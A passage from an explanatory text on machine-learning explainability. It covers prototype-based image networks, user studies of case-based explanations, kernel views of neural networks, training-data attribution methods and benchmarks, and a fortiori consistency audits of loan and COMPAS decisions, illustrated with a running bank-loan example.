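| Emperor beak | 1 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor neck patch | 3 | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal crest | 2 | 2 | 0 | 15 |

Image 1 gets 47 points for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network classifies it as a royal penguin. Image 2 gets 137 for emperor and 115 for royal. A display of only the best match would show a royal beak with a score of 8 for both images, even though the network classifies them differently.

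To prevent this, Soria and colleagues look for a sufficient reason made of prototype scores. One of their methods lists prototypes from the highest score down. It assumes the worst about the unlisted ones, which could have any score between zero and the lowest one listed. With only the royal beak listed, the worst case for image 1 is 216 points for emperor against 120 for royal, so the verdict isn't guaranteed. Listing the emperor neck patch, with its score of 3, limits every remaining prototype to 3. The worst case is then 81 points for emperor against 95 for royal, so royal wins whatever the other scores are. The explanation includes a prototype of the losing class, emperor, to show how weak the evidence for that class is.

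Real networks need much longer lists. On the bird photographs, the method listed an average of 217 prototypes for correct predictions and 352 for wrong ones. For car models, the averages were about 12 and 141. The average fell below ten, the number of prototypes in the standard display, only on handwritten digits. An unusually long list may therefore signal an error, but 217 pairs of patches are too many to read in practice. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, a 2025 survey, cites a study of 100 people in which longer explanations made participants slower and less satisfied. *Beyond $L_2$* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the method to newer networks that measure similarity by angles or probability densities.

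### Similar to the network, similar to a person

Even a complete list assumes that the network's measure of similarity matches the user's judgment, although the network compares numerical representations of the pictures the user sees. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments on ProtoPNet that test whether the two agree.

One experiment used photographs in which a network for identifying bird species had matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's head. After some pixels were changed by amounts too small for a person to notice, the network matched the same prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher score than before, and still named the right species.

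The other experiment involved no deliberate attack. Hoffmann and colleagues applied heavy JPEG compression, which leaves faint marks, to the training images of 100 of the 200 species. After training, the network gave compressed test images of those species high similarity scores. The scores dropped sharply for the uncompressed originals, which a person can barely tell apart from the compressed versions. The network was relying partly on the compression marks, which, like the identification codes on the scanned documents, were irrelevant but predicted the label. Its explanation made this harder to see because it displayed one bird part next to another.

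Hoffmann and colleagues call for caution but don't dismiss the method. On unaltered photographs the matches usually looked plausible, and training on perturbed images made them more robust but reduced accuracy somewhat. But a plausible match is weak evidence that the network is using the right features. *Birds look like cars* (2025) presents an extreme example, a deliberately manipulated network that classifies birds with 85% accuracy by their resemblance to prototypes from photographs of cars.

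A matched pair also doesn't show which property matched. Two patches might be similar in colour, shape or texture, just as P might resemble D in income or debt. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) therefore adds a method that explains ProtoPNet's prototypes after training. A more recent network, LucidPPN, tries to separate colour from shape, but *OPAL* (2026) notes that LucidPPN first needs another model to find the object's parts. *OPAL* replaces ProtoPNet's several training stages with one.

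Other recent designs tidy up the prototypes. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) looks for prototypes that mix two concepts. If the patches that match a prototype fall into two or more distinct groups, the program flags it, and the network can then split it in two and retrain only those two. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) deals with prototypes that all settle on the same conspicuous part of the object. Earlier networks penalised this during training, but the pressure to classify correctly overwhelmed the penalty, so the new design builds the separation into the geometry of the network's internal space. Both changes make a display easier to read. Neither rules out a distinct, single-concept prototype that responds to compression marks, so an auditor would still have to repeat Hoffmann's tests. (Removing a bad prototype is another option, which a later section covers.)

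### Do similar cases help people notice errors?

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested four explanation methods on 950 people recruited online, with 50 in each study. Participants saw bird photographs without species names, so that they had to use the explanations instead of their own knowledge. Those who saw ProtoPNet's matches accepted 73.2% of its correct predictions, but also 53.6% of its wrong ones. If half of the predictions were wrong, participants would have judged about 60% of them correctly, compared with 50% by guessing. The equivalent figure for GradCAM, which highlights the important regions of a photograph without showing any past case, is about 53%.

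In another task, participants saw explanations for four candidate species and had to pick the correct one. When ProtoPNet had classified the photograph correctly, participants succeeded 54.5% of the time with its explanations, compared with 25% for guessing. With GradCAM, they succeeded 71.2% of the time. Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate how similar the matched patches were. For ProtoTree, a related network that arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, the correlation between human ratings and the network's scores was 0.06. For ProtoPNet, there was no significant relationship either.

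*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the design of these questions because people are unreliable when they give fine-grained ratings to vague concepts. The study also hid the similarity scores and grouped the prototypes by class, so participants couldn't follow the network's process. This criticism weakens the result about similarity ratings more than the one about wrong predictions, because participants still judged most of those predictions to be right.

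Dodge collects further evidence against showing similar cases. Binns and colleagues compared four styles of written explanation and found that case-based ones made decisions seem the least appropriate and fair. Dodge's own earlier study had the same result. One participant objected that the model had compared a defendant with only 22 identical people, of whom little more than half had reoffended. In a third study, van der Waa and colleagues found that explanations by example persuaded people to follow advice even when it was wrong, and didn't improve their performance compared with no explanation. Little evidence supports showing similar cases. A survey of 1,102 papers on explanation by example, which Dodge quotes, found fewer than five with adequate user testing.

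These findings don't all count against the method in the same way. The participant who complained about the 22 comparisons had noticed that the prediction rested on thin evidence, which an auditor would want to know. Low fairness ratings may mean that the explanation exposed a poor decision. The result from van der Waa and colleagues is more damaging because the examples made wrong advice more persuasive. Users' opinions are not enough to judge the method either. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan applications, 11 participants described example-based explanations as easy to understand and a fast way to compare applications. An explanation with both qualities can still lead a loan officer to accept a wrong refusal.

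P is the applicant most at risk from this, because an officer who sees only D and E will probably agree with the model. Kim and colleagues designed their four-way task partly to reduce this kind of confirmation bias, by making people weigh rival explanations together. The bank could do the same by always showing the nearest approvals beside the nearest refusals, so P's file would show B and C as well as D and E. For M, the display would still favour refusal.

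## Can a neural network's decision be traced to its training examples?

A neural network trained on the bank's seven loans would have no separate record of G to look up, because its weights would hold all it retained about the loans. *Data attribution* means estimating how much each training example contributed to an output. The estimates would be easiest to interpret if networks decided by resemblance to past cases, as the loan model does, but researchers disagree about how much they do.

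### Networks as kernel machines

One argument that they do is mathematical. A *kernel machine* scores a new situation $x$ by comparing it with the training cases:

$$y=\sum_i a_i K(x,x_i)+b$$

Here $K$ is a similarity measure called the kernel, $a_i$ is the weight of training case $i$, and $b$ is a constant. This works much like a similarity-weighted vote, except that a case's weight can be negative.

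Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proved that the usual way of training a neural network leads to a model of roughly this form. Gradient descent adjusts the weights in many small steps. In each step, every training case pushes the weights in the direction that brings the output on that case closer to the recorded verdict. The push also changes the output on $x$, and the change is larger if the two outputs depend on the same weights in the same way. Adding up these side effects over all cases and all steps gives the final output on $x$:

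$$f_T(x)=f_0(x)-\sum_i\int_0^T \ell_i'(t)\,\big[\nabla_w f_t(x)\cdot\nabla_w f_t(x_i)\big]\,dt$$

The outputs before and after training are $f_0(x)$ and $f_T(x)$. The term $\ell_i'(t)$ is the slope of the error on case $i$ at time $t$, which for squared error is proportional to the output minus the recorded verdict. The gradient $\nabla_w f_t(x)$ lists how much the output on $x$ would change with each weight. The bracket multiplies two such lists entry by entry and adds the results. Domingos calls its total over all of training the *path kernel*.

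This kind of similarity is odd because an applicant can be more similar to someone else than to themselves. A very simple network might multiply income and debt by one weight each and add the results. Its gradient for any applicant is just the applicant's two scores, so the bracket for N and G is 7 × 7 + 1 × 2 = 51. The bracket is 58 for N and A but only 50 for N and itself, so A is more similar to N than N is. In larger networks, inputs that are far apart can have similar gradients. Domingos gives the example of the peaks of a sine wave, which are all close together in gradient space.

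The proof assumes infinitely small training steps. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, found that ordinary steps cause significant error, and derived an exact version for classifiers that follows the steps actually taken. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extended Domingos's result to commonly used randomised training methods, but their formula gives the expected output over possible training runs, not the output of a particular run.

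In Domingos's formula, the weight of each training case depends on the new situation, whereas an ordinary kernel machine gives each case a fixed weight. This makes the formula less like a vote, and Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, consider the dependence difficult to interpret. The kernel, which measures similarity between cases, can also change during training. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) explains that a network of infinite width can keep the same kernel throughout, but practical networks often reshape theirs to suit the task.

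The main difficulty for an auditor is that the theorem applies to any differentiable model trained in this way, including one that ends up following an exact rule. Domingos thinks the theorem helps explain why networks can fail when an input is far from the training data. Courtois and colleagues found that networks handled simple tasks perfectly, but that a network trained to recover shapes from their boundaries failed on shapes too different from its examples. An auditor can use the theorem to divide an output among the training cases, but needs experiments to find out whether the output depended on the nearby ones.

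### Removing the neighbours

In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) removed training examples to test whether a network does arithmetic by relying on similar cases or by using a learned rule. They define case-based reasoning by behaviour and don't claim that the network looks anything up. A network that relies on similar cases should fail on questions close to the removed examples. If it has learned the rule, it shouldn't matter which examples are removed, as long as the rest are enough to teach the rule.

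Researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, to add two numbers from 0 to 99. After training on a random 70% of the sums, it got all the others right. They then trained a new copy on every sum outside a square block, in which both numbers were from 40 to 60. The block contained only 441 of about 10,000 sums, so this copy had more training data than the first. Within the block, it answered correctly near the edges but failed in the middle.

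Hu and colleagues call this method *leave-square-out*. They found similar holes when they moved the block, extended the numbers to 500 with a proportionally larger block, and used two larger models, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5. They also found holes in four other tasks, including addition in base 9 and word problems about chickens and rabbits. When the block was only 10 wide, GPT-2 made no mistakes, as one would expect if every missing sum still had a close neighbour in the training data.

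Teaching the model to write out each digit's calculation changed which sums it got wrong. It could now do 42 + 43 but not 47 + 48, which requires adding 4, 4 and a carried 1 in the tens column. Every sum with that step was in the block left out of training. Hu and colleagues conclude that the model was reciting steps it had seen. But someone adding by rule from a memorised table of single-digit sums with carries would fail the same questions if the table lacked that entry. The model's failure to work out the missing step is therefore weaker evidence that it relied on whole cases than its original failures were.

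The test also assumes that two sums are similar when their numbers are similar. A network might pass it and still rely on examples that are similar by the network's own measure, such as sums with the same digits in a different column. The test also needs plenty of data. If the bank removed A, B, C and G, the block around N, only refusals would remain, and no learner could work out from refusals alone when to approve a loan.

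### Getting it right when every neighbour is wrong

In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) designed a task in which relying on the nearest training examples must fail. Each cell in a row is 0 or 1, and all the cells update at once by a fixed rule. In the main version, a cell's next value is 1 if the cell and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s. Three cells can form eight patterns, and Gray hid the correct result for one of them during training.

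Suppose the hidden pattern is 111, whose result is 1. The three most similar patterns, 110, 101 and 011, all have the result 0, so a nearest-neighbour model with $k=1$ or $k=3$ wrongly predicts 0. It also predicts 0 with $k=5$, by three votes to two, and with all seven patterns, by four to three.

Small transformers (the network design behind current language models) sometimes recovered the missing result when Gray trained them to predict several updates in a row. A wrong guess for the hidden pattern then caused mistakes a step or two later, in cells where answers were checked during training. Only 8 of 80 short training runs succeeded, but 47 of 60 longer runs succeeded on patterns that had failed at first. With a related rule, none of ten runs succeeded when the network had to predict only one update. So a transformer can learn something that no similar example would suggest, if the data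 contain indirect evidence for it. Gray leaves open how often large language models do this.

Other recent experiments show that what a model learns from some examples can depend on the rest of its training data. A small model in *Assign and Add* (2026) needed about a quarter of all possible pairs of numbers before it could add the others. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), models trained only on addition struggled with numbers longer than those in training, but succeeded when they also practised related tasks on longer numbers. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) reports that examples of one rule can help or hinder the learning of another. A model learned one rule from 30% of its examples, but failed to learn it when the training set also included 5% of another rule's examples. In a different combination, a model learned a rule only because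 it had enough examples of the other rule. An auditor who looks only for similar cases could miss these effects.

High accuracy on unseen questions doesn't show that a network has learned a general rule either. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained transformers to convert a number to another base and pick out a given digit. The networks scored 99.83% on combinations of number and base that were missing from training. They can't have simply memorised those combinations, but Hu's random split showed that a model can do well on unseen questions when they have close neighbours in the training data.

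A single network may also use several methods at once. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found that language models did arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than an exact rule or a memory of past sums. Its neurons had simple roles, such as responding when a number falls within a certain range. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) notes that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in one model. Even memorised errors may depend on general methods. *Reason to Rote* (2025) traced the parts of language models that reproduced wrong training labels, and these appeared to include the parts that solved the problems correctly. If a loan network behaved in the same way, its memory of G's refusal would be added to whatever leads it to approve A, B and C.

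### Procedures shared by many documents

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) put 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions to each of two language models from the company Cohere, one with 7 billion weights and the other with 35 billion. They then estimated how much each of five million training documents had influenced each answer.

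Documents that influenced the answer to one problem about the slope of a line tended to influence the answers to other slope problems with different numbers. Most factual questions didn't show this pattern. Neither did most questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning, so surface similarity probably isn't the whole explanation. For the smaller model, the correct answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. Influential documents for slope problems often contained the formula for slope or computer code for it.

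This suggests that the models had learned a procedure from many documents, which is hard to reconcile with looking up similar sums. It is still consistent with Hu's result, because a model could learn a procedure from worked examples and fail at a step missing from those examples. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that language models sometimes retrieve answers and that their reasoning can be brittle.

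The five million documents were also only a sample of the training data, so the model might have relied on rare documents outside it, although Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic. They ignored the later fine-tuning stage, and all their evidence depends on the quality of the influence estimates.

### What influence means

The natural way to find out what an example contributed is to train the model again without it. If $\theta$ stands for the trained weights, $\theta_{-z}$ for the weights after training without example $z$, and $f$ for the output in question, the *leave-one-out* effect is

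$$f(\theta_{-z})-f(\theta)$$

A one-nearest-neighbour model's decision is easy to trace to its training examples. G is the only loan whose removal changes N's refusal to an approval, so the refusal is due entirely to G.

P's refusal is harder to trace. If the bank removes D, the model copies E instead. If the bank removes both, the model copies F, which is also a refusal. The model approves P only if the bank removes all three. Each case therefore has a leave-one-out effect of zero, even though together they cause the refusal.

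Retraining a neural network takes a lot of computation and its outcome is partly random, so the bank would have to train several networks with G and several without it to be sure that G made the difference. The bank also has to specify which change to the training data it is asking about. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that removing a document, giving it more weight and replacing the whole mixture of data are different changes, and that an estimate for one can't be used for another.

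*Influence functions* estimate the effect without retraining. They consider what would happen if training gave one example slightly more weight:

$$\mathcal I_f(z)=-\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$$

Reading the formula from right to left, $L(z,\theta)$ is the loss, or error, on example $z$, and its gradient points in the direction of weight change that increases that loss. The minus sign reverses this direction because extra emphasis on $z$ makes training reduce its loss. The matrix $H$, called the Hessian, describes how sharply the total loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ shrinks the movement in directions where the total loss curves sharply, because moving the weights there would raise the loss on the other examples, and allows more movement where it is nearly flat. The gradient of $f$ then converts the movement of the weights into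 a change in the output. Removing one of $m$ examples lowers its weight in the total loss by $1/m$, so the estimated effect of removal is $-\mathcal I_f(z)/m$.

In a very crude loan model, for example, the bank gives every applicant the same score $\theta$, chosen to minimise the average of $\tfrac12(\theta-v)^2$ over the seven loans, where $v$ is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. That score is 3/7, or about 0.429. For G, the loss gradient is 0.429, and both $H$ and the gradient of the output are 1, so the influence is −0.429. The formula predicts that removing G would raise the score by 0.429/7, or about 0.061. Retraining on the other six loans gives a score of 3/6, so the actual rise is about 0.071.

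Large networks need much rougher approximations. The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, which for Ruis's smaller model would be about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC, which treats the network's layers as independent, and they included only some of the weights. Even so, ranking all the training data for one question would take about as much computing as the original training, so they worked with a sample.

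### Cause and likeness

Some methods keep the retraining but spread it over many examples. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, mention several that train models on random subsets of the data. In a *datamodel*, a method introduced by Ilyas and colleagues in 2022, the researcher then fits a simple formula that predicts the output from the examples included:

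$$\hat f(S)=\beta_0+\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i$$

Here $S$ is the subset and $\beta_i$ is the average contribution of example $i$. This average can reveal shared responsibility that leave-one-out misses. The six loans other than D form 64 possible subsets. For 13 of them, adding D would change the one-nearest-neighbour model's verdict on P from approval to refusal. The count is also 13 for E and for F, but only one for G.

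*Gradient similarity* is an alternative to influence functions that needs less computation because it leaves out the Hessian and multiplies the two loss gradients directly. This product estimates how much one small training step on $z$ would reduce the loss on the new question. Some versions add up these products over training, which makes them similar to Domingos's formula.

*Embedding similarity* compares the numerical representations of two texts, taken either from the network itself or from a separate model, without changing the training data. Word-overlap methods such as BM25, a standard formula in search engines, compare the texts directly. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, note that methods based on representations assume that close examples are influential.

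| Method | What it computes | Cause or likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | The change in the output when training omits one example | Measures cause, but can miss examples that back each other up |
| Datamodels | An example's average effect across many random subsets | Measures cause, up to the error of the fitted formula |
| Influence functions | The predicted effect of a slight change in an example's weight | Estimates cause |
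| Gradient similarity | The predicted effect of a small training step on the example | Estimates cause more roughly |
| Embedding similarity | The closeness of two numerical representations | Measures likeness |
| Word overlap | The words that two texts share | Measures likeness |

An auditor who searches the network's internal space for the loans nearest to N may well find G. But the same search would find G even if the bank had added G to the file after training, when it could no longer affect the network.

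### How well the methods work now

Attribution methods are hard to test because usually nobody knows which training examples were responsible for an output. Yu and colleagues' Controlled Attribution Benchmark, released in October 2026, avoids this problem by using invented facts. They fine-tuned a language model with 4 billion weights on documents about, for example, a made-up function that always returns the same value, so only those documents could have taught the model the answer. In a second task, the documents taught made-up rules for sorting objects into queues, such as where to send a stalled vehicle. If 50 documents teach a fact, a method's score, or *recall*, is the share of those 50 that the method ranks in its top 50.

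Recall fell sharply when more documents repeated the same fact. On the function task, TRAK, a popular gradient-based method, scored about 0.9 when each fact had one document and below 0.1 when it had 50. EK-FAC fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Yu and colleagues then added distractors, documents worded like the test question but about a different function. TRAK's recall dropped to almost zero, and EK-FAC's also fell. On the sorting task, no gradient-based method scored above 0.32. BM25 did well throughout, but the invented names and the attributes in the rules made the right documents easy to find.

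Part of the decline with repetition may occur because each repeated document really has less effect. When 50 documents contain the same fact, removing one may hardly matter, just as removing D doesn't help P. A method that perfectly predicted leave-one-out effects could therefore score badly on recall. But Yu and colleagues also found a flaw in the methods, which they call *dilution*. The evidence in a document usually lies in a few tokens (words or pieces of words), and averaging over the whole document obscures it.

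Their first fix changes the loss used to compute the gradients. Language models normally train on the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Yu and colleagues replace it with the negative log-odds, $-\log[p/(1-p)]$. Differentiating the two by $p$ gives $-1/p$ and $-1/[p(1-p)]$, so

$$\nabla L_{\text{cross-entropy}}=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

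Once a model has learned a fact well, $p$ is close to 1 and the cross-entropy gradient is close to zero. At $p=0.99$, it is a hundredth of the log-odds gradient. The usual method therefore gives very little weight to the tokens that state the fact, because the model has learned them.

The second fix averages only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, such as the top ten. In one function test with distractors, plain gradient similarity had a recall of 0.01. Using only the top tokens raised it to 0.30, changing the loss raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Across six methods, the two fixes together added between 35 and 72 percentage points on average.

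Yu and colleagues also removed the top-ranked documents from another dataset and retrained the model, a procedure that a later section covers. With the new loss, removing the documents TRAK ranked highest lowered accuracy by 40%, compared with 8% with the old loss. With both fixes, the drop for EK-FAC rose from 30% to 46%. The choice of tokens made little difference here, so the new loss has stronger evidence behind it. Both fixes still need testing on longer answers, since the benchmark covers only single-token answers. An auditor using real data would also have no known answers to help choose the number of tokens.

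Dilution might also partly explain why Ruis and colleagues found so few answers to the mathematical questions near the top of their rankings. They used EK-FAC to score whole documents with cross-entropy, and simple sums such as 7 − 4 = 3 probably occur in many documents. Dilution wouldn't so easily explain why the same documents influenced many slope problems.

The choice of method can also change the list. In a comparison published in November 2026, Schoenegger and Roth applied 12 attribution methods to seven language models, each fine-tuned on five datasets. Methods that used the same kind of information tended to agree, at least about which of two documents was more influential, but methods of different kinds mostly disagreed. The rankings from gradients and from embeddings were almost unrelated. These patterns were similar across models. Schoenegger and Roth didn't retrain models to check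 the rankings, so the comparison doesn't show which method is right.

In individual examples, Schoenegger and Roth found that BM25 often matched texts because they shared a standard instruction or template. Gradients and internal representations sometimes grouped texts by the behaviour they taught, placing refusals of unsafe requests near statements about when the model's knowledge ends. Schoenegger and Roth warn that people could pick the method that supports the conclusion they want. An auditor can guard against this by choosing the method before seeing any results and also reporting results from a different kind of method.

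Matlin and colleagues, also writing in November 2026, argue that attribution should be judged by whether it improves decisions about *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a huge collection of text. A ranking of documents applies only to the model it was computed for, so they want researchers to use rankings to identify properties of useful data, then test those properties on new data. They say selection based on attribution should produce better models than methods that need less computation, given the same total budget, including the computation used for attribution. They report no experiments and accept that failing this comparison would refute their position.

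This test makes sense for a developer deciding what to train on next, but an auditor wants to explain a particular decision. A method that is useless for choosing new loan records could still help the bank find G, and a filter that improves average accuracy might not help explain N's refusal.

### What an auditor may conclude

Matlin and colleagues separate five questions about training data, each of which needs its own evidence. The loan examples in the table show how each question would arise in an audit.

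| Question | Evidence needed | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which examples contributed? (Did G contribute to N's refusal?) | Attribution scores for a stated output and a stated change to the data | Whether those examples would be useful in later training |
| What might explain the contribution? (Was it G's similar scores?) | Inspection of the examples and of rival explanations | Whether the network really depends on that pattern |
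| Does the pattern predict new outcomes? (Will similar applicants also be refused?) | Predictions tested on separate evidence | What would happen if the data changed |
| Does changing the data help? (Would relabelling G help?) | A comparison that isolates the change and checks for side effects | Whether the explanation was right and whether the change would work elsewhere |
| How do the examples shape the computation? (Where in the network does G have its effect?) | Separate evidence linking the data, the network's internal state and its behaviour | Which data would be best in future |

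A list of influential examples alone addresses only the first question. If the method estimates causal influence and has passed a retraining test on a similar model, the auditor may treat the top examples as likely contributors and read those files first. If the method measures similarity, the auditor does not yet have evidence that the listed files affected the verdict. Neither kind of list shows that the network compared the applicant with those people.

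As with the label-flipping scores of Chakarov and colleagues, a high rank doesn't prove that an example is wrong. A wrong example can also rank low if the method dilutes its effect, other examples have a similar effect, or the sample leaves it out.

Only repeated retraining, with and without G, could show that G caused the refusal. Even that wouldn't help with M, because no loan in the training data records a guarantor.

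## Can past decisions be checked for consistency without a rule?

An auditor can also compare past decisions with one another, without asking how any model reached them. The bank refused G but approved B, who had the same income and more debt. If debt counts against an applicant and the two don't differ in any other relevant way, at least one decision is wrong. The auditor can tell this without a reference verdict on either case or a rule for who deserves a loan.

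Lawyers argue in the same way from precedent. A court that has ruled for one plaintiff should also rule for a later plaintiff whose case is even stronger. This is reasoning *a fortiori*, and the philosopher John Horty turned it into a formal theory called the *result model*. Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, extended the theory and wrote software that applies it to datasets. (Horty also has a *reason model*, which takes account of the reasons that courts give. A later section covers it.)

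### How the result model works

The model describes each situation by its values on several *dimensions*. A dimension is a feature with an order, which specifies the values that favour each verdict. For the bank, higher income and lower debt favour approval. A situation $y$ is at least as strong as a situation $x$ for a verdict $s$ if it is at least as strong on every dimension $d$:

$$x\preceq_s y \iff x_d\preceq_s y_d\ \text{ for every } d$$

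The order reverses for the opposite verdict, so an applicant who is stronger for approval is weaker for refusal. A case base *forces* the verdict $s$ on $y$ if it contains a case $x$ with that verdict and $x\preceq_s y$. For example, the bank's approval of B, who had an income of 7 and a debt of 3, forces approval for anyone with an income of at least 7 and a debt of at most 3. It does not force a verdict on an applicant with an income of 9 and a debt of 4, who has a higher income than B but also more debt. The model has no weights or distances, so a higher income cannot offset a higher debt.

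A stored case is *inconsistent* if the case base forces the opposite verdict on it. The consistency percentage is the share of stored cases that are consistent. A case base is *complete* if it forces a verdict on every possible situation. If it is both consistent and complete, it gives exactly one verdict on every possible situation, so it works as a classifier.

Completeness is sometimes impossible. Suppose a court rates defendants as high or low risk, and youth and previous offences both count towards high risk. Van Woerkom and colleagues imagine a defendant one year older than anyone rated high-risk, with one more offence than anyone rated low-risk. No precedent forces either rating on this person, and another such defendant is always possible, however many cases the court adds.

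A *landmark* is a case whose verdict the other cases don't already force. The landmarks alone force everything that the whole case base forces, so an auditor can read just the landmarks to learn what a large file commits the bank to. Adding cases never cancels a forced verdict, though it can create a conflict with one.

### The seven loans

B and C each force approval for G, and G forces refusal for B and C. A does not conflict with G because A's income is higher. So B, C and G are inconsistent and the other four cases are consistent, and the bank's score is 4/7, or 57%.

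G is also the only landmark among the refusals, since D, E and F all have less income and more debt than G. If the bank uses whole-number scores, there are 121 possible pairs of income and debt, and G forces refusal on 72 of them. Once the bank corrects G, the remaining refusals force refusal on only 22 pairs. The approvals force approval on 19, and the other 80 pairs have no forced verdict.

| Applicant | Forced verdict with G as filed | Forced verdict with G corrected | Panel's verdict |
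|---|---|---|---|
| N (income 7, debt 1) | Approval, by B and C | Approval, by B, C and G | Approval |
| P (income 4, debt 5) | Refusal, by G | None | Approval |
| M (income 3, debt 7) | Refusal, by D and G | Refusal, by D | Approval |

The check works best for case N. Cases B and C require approval of N even while the error in case G is still on file, so an auditor could catch the model's wrong refusal without first finding G.

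For P, the clerical error forces a refusal. Once the error is corrected, the check gives no verdict, because P is better off than everyone the bank rightly refused and worse off than everyone it approved, so no precedent applies. For M, the check supports the wrong verdict because the file contains no guarantor.

Correcting G also makes the nearest-neighbour model consistent for every possible pair of applicants. Every approved case now has more income and less debt than every refused case, so extra income or less debt always moves an applicant closer to the approved cases relative to the refused ones. The model still refuses P and M. Consistency is a weak requirement, because a bank that refused everybody would score 100%.

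### Which of the conflicting cases is wrong?

Removing G makes the case base consistent, but so does removing both B and C. The check detects the conflict but doesn't determine whether the mistake is in G or in B and C.

One way to choose is to delete as few cases as possible. Peters, Bex and Prakken (2023), in *Model- and data-agnostic justifications with A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation*, report that Prakken and Ratsma did this in earlier experiments and had to delete 0.32%, 3.20% and 11.35% of the cases in three datasets. The method would correctly delete G, but if the bank's mistakes had been B and C instead, it would still have deleted G, the one sound decision. If the bank adds M to the file as an approval, M will conflict with D. Both verdicts are right, and deleting either one would remove the conflict, so the method can't choose between them.

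Peters and colleagues prefer to keep every case and score its *authoritativeness*, the degree to which the rest of the case base supports citing it. Suppose the bank uses one of the simpler measures they tried, which is the share of other cases at least as strong for a verdict that received that verdict. Five cases are at least as strong for refusal as G, and the bank refused three of them (D, E and F), so G scores 3/5. B and C each score only 1/2, because the two cases at least as strong for approval are A, which the bank approved, and G, which it refused. G, the clerical error, would therefore be the most authoritative of the three. D, E and F support G only because they are such obvious refusals that they would support almost any refusal.

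Courts break such ties with information beyond the facts of the cases. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025), in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, formalise the common-law principle that the more recent decision of the higher court prevails. A higher court can also overrule a precedent, which then stops binding later courts. A bank could similarly let a senior officer's latest decision override a junior's. This would settle which decision to follow, but the bank would follow the clerk's entry for G if it were the latest from the highest office.

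### Decisions and outcomes

The check also needs the right kind of data. Van Woerkom and colleagues applied it to records of 5,873 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, which the news organisation ProPublica published. The "verdict" in each record was whether the person reoffended within two years. Only 8% of the cases were consistent.

A few landmarks caused many of the inconsistencies. One was a 23-year-old man with 11 previous offences who did not reoffend. By the a fortiori constraint, nobody with a milder record should have reoffended, but 1,765 such people did. Another was a 49-year-old woman with no previous offences who did reoffend, and her record conflicts with those of 2,296 people who didn't.

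These records are inconsistent but not faulty, because one person's reoffending doesn't oblige people with worse criminal histories to reoffend. To test this explanation, van Woerkom and colleagues reduced the data to age and number of previous offences, and replaced the outcomes with the verdicts of a simple rule. The rule predicted reoffending for anyone aged 18 to 20, anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three. Consistency rose from 4% to 100%, with only six landmarks among 907 cases. The bank should therefore check its officers' decisions rather than its repayment records, since a rich borrower may default while a poor one repays.

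### Auditing COMPAS

The same Florida data include scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. These scores are decisions, so it is reasonable to expect them to be consistent. Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024) checked 11,671 records in *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset*.

COMPAS gives scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts, so each earlier score sets an upper or lower limit on later ones. Suppose a 30-year-old woman with one previous offence scored 5 out of 10, and a 20-year-old man with four offences scored 8. Youth, previous offences and being male all count towards a higher score here. A 25-year-old woman with two previous offences should score between 5 and 8.

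The audit covered three risks (failing to appear in court, reoffending, and reoffending violently), each in three formats. The program produces a raw number, converts it to a decile from 1 to 10 that ranks the defendant against a reference population, and then converts the decile to a label of low, medium or high. The auditors compared the scores with five facts about each defendant, including age and number of previous offences. Between 0% and 14% of the scores were consistent, depending on the risk, the format and the method for ordering the dimensions.

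Van Woerkom and colleagues attribute this mostly to missing information. COMPAS also uses facts that ProPublica couldn't obtain, such as drug problems. If the 25-year-old woman scored 4, her score would seem to break the constraint, but it could be consistent if the 30-year-old had a much worse drug problem. D and M would conflict for the same reason. Such a low score therefore shows only that the published facts are not enough to check whether COMPAS treats people consistently.

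The program also recommends a level of supervision from 1 to 4, based mainly on its own risk scores. For these recommendations, the auditors had nearly all the relevant inputs, and consistency was much higher. The table gives the percentages for each format of the risk scores.

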